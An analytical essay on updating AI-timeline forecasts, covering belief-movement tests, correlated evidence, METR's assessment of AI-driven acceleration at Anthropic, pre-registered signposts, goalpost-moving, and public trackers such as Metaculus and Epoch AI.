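A forecaster who responds only partly to new evidence leaves the rest of the update for later. Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 20% to 60%, but the forecaster closes only a quarter of the remaining gap each month. The forecast goes to 30%, then 37.5%, then about 43%. Anyone watching can predict that it will rise again, including the forecaster, who should therefore have moved to 60% at once.

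Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test that needs no view on what the right forecast was. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

A forecast's movement can be measured as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as the probability times one minus the probability. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so total movement should on average equal the initial uncertainty. For a forecast that begins at 40%, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

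The table shows three invented paths for an event that does happen in the end.

| Path of the forecast | Movement | Uncertainty at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 40%, 80%, 100% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 40%, 80%, 30%, 90%, 100% | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Small steps count for very little once squared, so the first path has only a quarter of the expected movement. Someone whose forecasts usually look like the first path is probably under-reacting, while someone whose forecasts usually look like the third is probably over-reacting.

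However, a single forecast that creeps steadily in one direction doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so whenever he wins, a rational observer's forecast will have crept upwards. Similarly, a timeline forecaster who thinks a serious obstacle could appear in any month should shorten their timeline a little each month without one, and lengthen it a lot if one appears.

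Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, so forecasters in general seem to change their minds too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile this with under-reaction. In an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they will overreact to an ordinary model release and underreact to something like METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra's March revision, based on one very uncertain time horizon, fits the pattern of overreacting to weak evidence.

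The AI Futures Project's record is harder to judge because the test requires the probability of one fixed event, and the project's headlines mostly give median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test fails for a series of expected values unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was each time, and the same problem arises with medians. A two-year shift is a much bigger change for someone who was sure of the date to within a year than for someone whose range covers half a century.

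The AI Futures Project's last three revisions all brought its dates forward, but the one before pushed them back, and the project subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of under-reaction.

A more revealing test is whether people ignored evidence they already had. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The AI Futures Project's August forecast came out before that card, but anyone who ignored the card in September and then moved a long way in November probably reacted too little to the card.

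### Evidence with a shared cause

Forecasters can multiply two likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. This means that if we knew whether timelines were short, learning one observation would not help us predict the other. Indicators of AI progress rarely meet this condition, because one good model can improve many of them at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 25% probability that timelines are short. A strong new model has a 60% chance of appearing this year if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. Each of three tests has a 95% chance of showing a record if the model appears and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

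| What the forecaster counts | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 2.6 | 46% |
| Three records, correctly | 3.0 | 50% |
| Three records, as if independent | 17 | 85% |

The second and third records add almost no evidence that the model is strong, because the first had already nearly established it. They mainly rule out a fluke on one test.

Epoch AI, for example, found an acceleration on three measures, and the arrival of reasoning models seemed to explain all three. A forecaster who had already accounted for reasoning models should have treated those results as little more than confirmation.

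Reports and opinions can also share a source. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and METR published its assessment. Cotra then concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Nearly all the evidence behind these three announcements came from Anthropic's internal data.

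The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo wrote that they had agreed "independently". But as Lifland and colleagues explain, the methods are alternative ways of estimating how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. All three share the rest of the model, which estimates when AI will be that capable, so if it has progress going too slowly, all three dates will be too late.

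If each of the three methods had a typical error of 12 months and the errors were independent, averaging the methods would cut the error to about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be off by about 11 months. The agreement between the methods is some evidence, because they could have disagreed about the required capability, but it can't reveal a fault in the part they share.

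### The update of 10 November

Less than three months later, METR's assessment suggested that the model had such a fault. METR put the pace at 1.9x and guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase. Together, these figures imply an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7x, far more than Lifland and colleagues had expected by November. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the group used its model to reproduce the rough path of the *AI 2027* scenario, which reached 1.7x in about April 2027. On this measure reality was five months ahead, although in August the group had judged that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

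The 1.7x figure is uncertain. AI's contribution would be anywhere from 1.2x to 2.6x under METR's wider range for the overall pace (1.3x to 3x), and 1.4x under Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share.

#### Filtering the model's runs

Each run of the AI Futures Model samples a value for each of the model's many uncertain inputs and produces one possible history, with a date for each milestone. To account for METR's estimate, the group kept the existing inputs but used only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027.

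This is a simple form of Bayes' rule, in which runs that match the observation keep their full weight and the rest get none. The surviving runs give early dates partly because their AI already has good research taste. In the typical surviving run, the AI's research taste matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

The method has two weaknesses here. First, fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's runs reached 1.7x in time, so the result depends on the most extreme histories the model can produce, which nobody had much reason to check closely. Second, a strict filter treats METR's rough estimate as a fact. The example below uses invented numbers to show what happens if we allow that the estimate might be wrong.

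| True acceleration due to AI | Chance before the report | Chance that METR would estimate about 1.7x | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| 1.3x to 1.7x | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Below 1.3x | 76% | 5% | 39% |

Someone who trusted the old model this much should conclude that METR had probably overestimated. But the surprise is also a reason to distrust the model. Suppose that in August there was a 15% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that 1.7x had a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. The report would then raise the chance that the model was badly wrong to 57%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault, considering different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but could not reach strong conclusions.

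#### Why a second data point gave later dates

The group then added a second condition, that AI's contribution had been only 1.2x in May 2026. The predicted dates became later because, although going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is very fast, the runs that reached 1.7x by November had typically grown even faster.

In a simple extrapolation, the date when the acceleration reaches 3x depends on how quickly it rose to 1.7x in November. If it was 1.2x in May, AI's contribution above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, the acceleration would reach 3x about five months after November. If it was only 1.1x in May, the contribution doubled every 2.1 months, and the acceleration would reach 3x in just over three months. The November figure is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an earlier measurement.

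#### The simpler extrapolations

The group also used several methods that leave out most of the model.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertain inputs |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
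| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The second row is perhaps the most persuasive, because the milestone arrives in 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace. The fifth row is much less persuasive to a doubter, because it assumes a software-only singularity, which people like Erdil dispute.

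Most of these six dates rely on measurements from Anthropic, and several use the same recent rise in its models' abilities, so they are not independent evidence. If Anthropic has had an unusually good year, most of the dates are too early. The group concludes that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, which is more cautious than the February median, and that caution seems right. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

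### Why readers of one report moved by different amounts

Davidson moved further on when AI will automate AI research than on whether progress will then keep accelerating. AI was both better at research than he had realised and improving faster, which bears directly on the date. The second question depends on a loop with three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
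2. More labour increases the total research effort. He moved only slightly here, because compute could still become a bottleneck later.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI. He thinks this is a little stronger than before, since reinforcement learning brought more progress than the effort behind it would have suggested.

The loop accelerates only if each round produces more progress than the last. For example, it accelerates if 10 points of progress lead to 12 more and then 14.4, but fades if they lead to 8 and then 6.4. A stronger first stage helps, but a weak second stage can still keep the loop below the break-even point. Even then, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

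He also notes that doubting AI's role doesn't remove the whole surprise. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up, but denies that AI's labour caused it, has to conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. That changes their estimate for the third stage instead of the first.

One report can justify different likelihood ratios for different claims. Suppose the ratio is 5 for the claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and 1.5 for the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow if it does. Someone who began at 30% on the first claim and 40% on the second moves to 68% and 50%. Their probability that both will happen rises from 12% to 34%.

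Mowshowitz made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He thought the report confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their internal progress. He had expected something like it, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. A week later, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were now overreacting.

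His forecast therefore ended up fairly close to the AI Futures Project's, although he moved much less. The size of an update depends partly on what someone expected, so it doesn't show how seriously they take the evidence. But people can easily claim afterwards that they expected a result, so such a claim deserves more trust when a dated forecast supports it.

Another reason sceptics changed their forecasts only slightly is that the data cannot separate the competing theories. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes this argument about time horizons, using a method from exam scoring that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. If steady and accelerating growth fit the points equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The argument does not apply directly to the assessment of Anthropic, which used different data. But METR's estimates in that assessment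 also varied widely with its modelling assumptions, so the published scores alone justify only a modest update.

A different reason applies to people who forecast economic change. Two months before METR's assessment, Moll and Imas (2026) already accepted in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's abilities was under way. They still thought growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggested 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, because AI would affect output only after long and variable delays. Such a forecast already assumes very capable AI, so news of faster AI research should move it only a little, to allow for the chance that much stronger AI would also shorten the delays.

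### Likelihood ratios for some possible developments

Each ratio below is the probability of a development if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2028, divided by its probability if one arrives later. The ratios are illustrative judgements, and a forecaster should lower the ratio for any development that overlaps with evidence they have already counted. A very high ratio requires a development that would be almost impossible if arrival were later. If the development has at least a 5% chance of occurring in that case, its ratio can't exceed 20.

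| Development | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets an ECI record close to the existing trend | About 1 | 25% | People with short and long timelines both expect it |
| AI solves another famous mathematics problem | 1 to 1.1 | 25–27% | It mostly repeats the evidence of autumn 2026 |
| The head of an AI company predicts superintelligence within two years | 1 to 1.1 | 25–27% | Company leaders may say this in either case, though they also have private information |
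| A model does better than experts on day-long research tasks with clear scores | 1 to 1.2 | 25–29% | Many forecasters already expect it |
| Two companies' models score five months ahead of the ECI trend, and the lead lasts for a year | 1.3 to 1.6 | 30–35% | A one-off jump would explain it about as well as faster progress |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has sped up progress by 1.7x at a second company | 2 to 3 | 40–50% | It would rule out explanations peculiar to Anthropic, but the evaluators' methods might share METR's errors |
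| METR returns to Anthropic in late 2027 and finds the pace back at 1.2 times the old one | 0.3 to 0.5 | 9–14% | The acceleration of 2026 would look like a temporary gain |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, and judges don't know which work is whose | 5 to 10 | 63–77% | It would test the research taste that the milestone requires, and few people with long timelines expect it soon |

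## Setting signposts in advance and holding to them

Forecasters can easily fool themselves if they choose a likelihood ratio after seeing the result. Someone with long timelines can decide they expected a record score all along, and someone with short timelines can call a disappointing year a delay. Both are harder if the forecaster has already written down what each result would mean.

### A complete signpost

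Most published predictions about AI lack at least one element that a signpost needs. The invented example below includes them all and tests the claim that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2028, which the forecaster thinks is 25% likely.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The highest ECI of any model |
| Threshold | 195 or more |
| Date | Models released by 30 November 2027 |
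| Source | Epoch AI's website on 31 December 2027, ignoring later revisions |
| Judge | A named person whom forecasters on both sides accept |
| If the scale changes | The judge converts scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
| If the tests run out | The judge records "no valid score" |
| If leading companies pause training | The deadline moves back by the length of the pause |

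The threshold is based on the three explanations of Claude Fable 5.2's record. By November 2027, the best score should be about 182 if the model was just early on the old trend, 188 if the record was a one-off jump, and 202 if progress now runs at twice the old pace. A threshold of 195 separates the last explanation from the other two.

The forecaster then writes down how likely each result is if the claim is true and if it is false, which fixes the size of the update.

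| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 or more | 45% | 12% | 3.75 | 56% |
| Below 195 | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 14% |
| No valid score | 15% | 8% | 1.9 | 38% |

People usually leave out the last row. A very strong model could nearly master most of the tests and still end up without a score. This is more likely if progress is fast, so a forecaster who cancelled the question would discard evidence for short timelines.

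### The METR staff poll

Measures of AI fail often enough that the people who run them plan for it. For example, when METR staff answered an informal poll in late 2025 about the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, their forecasts assumed that METR would still be reporting something comparable. On average, they gave a 68% chance of more than 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% chance of more than 32 hours (10 respondents).

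They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and the several solutions it was working on might all fail.

METR's November figure of 27 hours falls within the 16-to-32-hour range that its staff thought most likely. But it comes from new, harder tasks, so reasonable judges could disagree about whether it is comparable to the old measure. If METR's staff saw a 40% risk of an unclear result within about a year, an outsider who bases a signpost on someone else's test should allow for a similar risk.

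### Newman's two scenarios

In January 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, published a list of signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He described the fastest and slowest futures he could argue for, then looked for differences the public would be able to see. On the slow path, AI would have no drastic effect by 2035. Even on the fast path, he could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

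If the world was on the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. The right-hand column compares some of them with the evidence at the end of 2026.

| Sign of the fast path | End of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clearly superhuman scores on very hard tests such as FrontierMath | Yes |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes, by about 80% this year |
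| A larger model that is much better at many things, preferably by the end of 2025 | Late, since GPT-4.5 disappointed and the stronger examples came in 2026 |
| Reasoning skill spreads to tasks without clear right answers | Partly |
| People widely use agents for long tasks in open settings such as the internet | Partly |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Disputed |

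This looks more like the fast path than the slow one. But Newman gave few thresholds, so someone with long timelines could mark the last three as failures and someone with short timelines could mark them as successes. He also didn't say how far any result should move a forecast.

Starting from two complete scenarios is still a good method, because the author must also describe what slow progress would look like. In Newman's slow scenario, models excelled at neatly defined problems but agents disappointed people, which is close to what some sceptics think has happened. He thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made it partly visible to outsiders.

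### Choosing questions with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to help forecasters pick out which signs in a long list deserve attention. Experts suggest events that could happen by a certain date. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be if the event did or did not happen. The researchers keep the questions that should change the forecast most, then repeat the process for later dates, so that the questions branch like a tree.

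A simple way to rank questions is by average movement:

average movement = chance of yes × change after yes + chance of no × change after no

The table applies this to a 25% forecast, with invented numbers and ignoring the direction of each change.

| Question about 2027 | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve another famous mathematics problem? | 90% | 25.5% | 20.5% | 0.9 points |
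| Will outside evaluators find that AI has sped up progress by 1.7x at a second company? | 30% | 40% | 18.6% | 9 points |
| Will a leading AI company replace all its researchers with AI? | 1% | 90% | 24.3% | 1.3 points |

The third event is a poor signpost, even though it would be by far the most dramatic, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing from it. The second is much more useful because its outcome is uncertain and the forecast would change either way.

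The ranking depends on the forecasters' guesses about how they would react, which can be wrong. It also depends on who is asking, so two people who disagree should look for a question on which they expect different answers, even if a third person would find it uninformative.

### Greenblatt's checkpoints for Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. It gave no detailed checkpoints. Greenblatt supplied some in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He shortened the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and worked backwards from March 2027.

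| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt gave powerful AI only a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He expected AI to provide a 1.75x speed-up and complete tasks nearly a day long by the end of 2026. He also set the start of July 2027 as the date for judging Anthropic's prediction, which would be clearly false if AI obviously could not automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by then.

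He then wrote down how he would react to different results:

- If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his timelines slightly later and lower his chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. He thought Anthropic should admit that it had been wrong.
- If AI matched the June checkpoint, he would give full automation of AI research about a 20% chance by May 2027, with a median around mid-2029.
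- If progress fell between the two paths, he would shorten his own timelines, while Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

The results so far are split. In a later post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt put the speed-up for research engineers from Claude Mythos Preview at about 1.75x. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so AI had reached his end-of-year figure many months early. His 1.75x estimate was also close to the 1.8x he had set for March on Anthropic's path.

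The same post has a formula for converting staff speed-ups into overall progress:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's November estimates imply, the formula gives a labour speed-up of about 3.7x, which is between the June and September checkpoints. But AI is nowhere near usually completing tasks that take many months inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So the labour speed-up looks like Anthropic's path, but the length of tasks AI can complete falls far short of it. Greenblatt's June condition required both, and a signpost that combines two measures needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

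#### What a true 4x would mean

Greenblatt wrote the later post because Anthropic had reported that its staff estimated a 4x productivity gain from Mythos Preview. This could mean only that staff get through their current tasks four times as fast. It could also mean that AI is as valuable as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which would be a much larger gain.

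Greenblatt said that if the second version were true, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3. He estimated the gain at about 1.55x. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if they learned that the gain was much lower than they thought. Measuring the gain could therefore bring the two sides closer together.

But the statement has no date. A 4x gain in April would have been a much bigger surprise than a 4x gain in October, after six more months of progress. Anyone applying Greenblatt's 1.3 years to the autumn figures has to guess how much of the rise he already expected.

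#### Predictions in pairs

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simpler design, scoring two predictions in each of five categories: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. The author had given the easier task in each pair about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of the year, and the harder one about 20%.

If those chances were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should succeed. Three or more successes among the harder tasks would happen only about 6% of the time if the tasks were independent, so that result would suggest that the author had set the chances too low. The pairs therefore test for errors in both directions. The author scored the pairs in August with a lot of help from AI models, which is a weakness because AI judges can accept work that people would reject.

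### Using a dated scenario as a yardstick

A forecaster can also write a detailed, dated story of the future they expect and later check whether events are still roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the story and adjusts the remaining dates. Kokotajlo explained this method in Lifland and colleagues' August update.

In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after the authors published the scenario in April 2025. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months take 28. Other paces give these dates:

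| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months from April 2025 | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | Early 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | Late 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | 23 | Early 2027 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the forecast date to mid-2028. By August, the group's estimate of the pace was 70–90%.

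The result depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58–66%, but the median over individual predictions was 84%, which would bring the date forward by about seven months. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from the previous autumn, had put events only about a month behind the scenario after five or six months, which is a pace of roughly 80%.

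Some individual predictions were also too high, and others too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would be 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The authors came to doubt two of their measures. One was a survey they had used to measure public interest in AI. It showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In August, they called this their biggest error and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

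The other measure was uplift. AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, so it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. It explains that its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. The grade therefore showed almost no growth, even though uplift had increased during the year, and AI Futures Project thought this was arguably too harsh.

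The low grade for uplift also poorly predicted the following months. By November, METR's estimates put AI's contribution to overall progress about five months ahead of the scenario. A single average pace can hide such a difference in the quantity that matters most for the remaining dates.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic set its own threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it adopted for managing the dangers of its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the wording. Anthropic would meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. It must also be plausible that AI's own work accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. A model that could replace all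 of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

The threshold is a clear number, 2x, but the company itself judges whether it has been reached, and much of the evidence is private. That mattered when the measurements came close to the threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

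METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. In its review of the previous risk report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had also found that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

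Anthropic's tests of individual models had become less useful by then. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, the best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

Several statements followed within nine days in November:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic says in an amended filing that it may soon meet the threshold |
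| 5 November | METR says that Anthropic may already have crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic seems to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares that it has met it |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

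The word "expect" was already in the policy that took effect in July, so Anthropic did not loosen the rule to fit the result. The word also makes sense in a safety rule because by the time test scores prove that progress has doubled, the faster research has already happened and precautions would come too late. In the November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time.

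For an outside forecaster, however, the same wording makes a poor signpost. When a company declares that it expects faster progress, outsiders learn its opinion but can't check the evidence behind it. People who had read METR's assessment five days earlier should have changed their forecasts very little after the declaration. The difference between 1.97x and 2x deserves even less weight, because METR's main estimate had an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, which is too wide to show whether the pace is above or below 2x.

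A better version for forecasters would ask an outside group to estimate the acceleration on a fixed date and publish a range, with a stated update for each part of the range. Results of 1.97x and 2.03x would then lead to almost the same update.

### Moving the goalposts and repairing them

Moving the goalposts means protecting a belief by changing the milestone, or what counts as evidence, after the result is known. But some changes are reasonable, because people often discover that a test did not measure what they cared about.

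For example, someone might once have chosen "an AI publishes a book" as a milestone for machine creativity. The program Racter met it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of mostly nonsensical prose that interested people because a computer had written it. It was sensible not to count Racter as a great step towards human-level AI, but anyone who had chosen that milestone should have admitted that it was a bad one.

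Three questions help to separate a fair repair from an excuse:

- Had the person pointed out the flaw before they knew the result?
- Would they make the same change if it hurt their side of the argument?
- Do they still report the old prediction and how it turned out?

The share of code that AI writes is a good example. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year, Greenblatt judged that the prediction had not come true, but he also argued that the share of code was a poor measure because it has no clear relation to useful output. Anthropic's share was over 90% in September 2026, about a year after the predicted date.

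Greenblatt can give that figure little weight without moving the goalposts, because he criticised the measure before Anthropic reached 90%. To be consistent, he should also give little weight to Amodei's missing his date. A sceptic who used the missed date against Amodei in 2025 but dismissed the measure in 2026 would fail the second test.

#### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is people's tendency to stop regarding a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the standard example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

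People were right to conclude that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought, because Deep Blue showed this directly. This change of view passes the second test only if people apply it in both directions. If a computer winning at chess is weak evidence that general AI is near, then computers losing at chess was only weak evidence that it was far away. The change passes the third test if people remember that they expected otherwise and become less confident about the next skill they consider a sure sign of intelligence.

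Many people fail to do that last part. After each AI success, they name another skill with the same confidence, treating their earlier mistakes as lessons about chess or mathematics rather than about their own judgement.

#### Public forecasts of AGI

Disputes about a public forecast often start over wording that seemed clear when the forecast was made. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI can now do, and carrying out long tasks as a smart employee would, which it still does unreliably. In July 2027, Anthropic's defenders could cite the theorems as evidence that the forecast came true, while its critics could cite the long tasks as evidence that it didn't. Greenblatt's definition makes this kind of dispute harder because he published it more than a year and a half before the deadline and invited corrections.

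A public prediction market on *AI 2027* shows how much a clarification can matter. In August 2025, the market's creator ruled that the claim that AI could do everything a computer science degree teaches would count as true only if there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a much harder standard, since a graduate who has passed every course may still need months of training at work.

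In October 2025 the creator also ruled that a prediction of more than $45 billion in revenue for 2026 meant the calendar-year total, not the annualised figure at year-end. Anthropic should pass on either measure. It took in about $33 billion in the first three quarters, and its run rate at the end of October implies at least $20 billion more. OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion, so it would pass only on the second measure.

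The revenue ruling came 14 months before the end of the period, when nobody knew which companies it would affect. The same ruling in December 2026 would have looked like an attempt to choose the winner, even if the reasons were equally good. The degree ruling is easier to criticise, because it replaced the original claim with a different one, but traders at least had more than a year to take it into account.

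*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. This is a useful safeguard while forecasts are still open, because it holds the grader as well as the forecaster to commitments made beforehand.

#### The AI Futures Project's changes

The AI Futures Project has changed its methods often enough to need the same tests. In August 2026 it stopped relying mainly on time horizons to forecast an Automated Coder and gave most weight to uplift. This revision is fair because Kokotajlo had already expressed doubts about time horizons in 2025 and the project's dates hardly moved, so the change did not rescue a failing forecast. Readers can also still select the old method on the project's website.

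The project also removed some old predictions from its August grading, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of the mid-2025 benchmarks was the coding test on which progress had been surprisingly slow, so removing such predictions may have raised the estimated pace. The group disclosed the change, and the February post still gives the original 65%, with a later note that the figure was more like 75%. To see how much of the rise came from faster progress, a reader would need both grades calculated on the same set of predictions.

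The change of condition is the hardest to judge. The project did not make clear until August that its forecasts leave out deliberate delays. The group can use that condition to excuse a late milestone but not an early one, so the change does badly on the first two tests. In its favour, the group announced the change before any of the main deadlines had passed and explained what its earlier documents had implied.

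The condition needs a limit, or the group could use it to excuse every miss. The group could state in advance which delays count and subtract only their actual length. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, so they could explain why a forecast was wrong by a month, but not by a year.

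## Public trackers and the record of past forecasts

People check signposts against figures published by METR, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and four other organisations. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports on trends in its results. Stanford University's AI Index collects data on AI from many sources.

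| Tracker | What it measures | Updates | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Length of tasks, mostly in software, that public models can complete | When METR has new estimates, sometimes months apart | Messy work that a program can't score |
| Epoch AI's capability and company data | Combined benchmark scores, and AI companies' revenue and computing power | As new models and figures come out | Benchmarks are tidier than real work, and private companies' finances often come from leaks |
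| AI Futures Model | Dates for the Automated Coder and later milestones | Roughly quarterly (April, August and November in 2026) | The dates depend heavily on inputs that the forecasters choose |
| Metaculus | The crowd's probabilities and dates for AI events | Continuously | Forecasters volunteer, and small differences in wording can move a date by years |
| LEAP | Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public | In repeated survey rounds | It records opinions, which have lagged behind events |
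| UK AI Security Institute's trends report | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Occasionally, with a first edition in December 2025 | It covers little of ordinary work or business |
| Stanford AI Index | Research, benchmarks, investment, adoption, laws and public opinion | Yearly | Much of the data is old by the time people use it |

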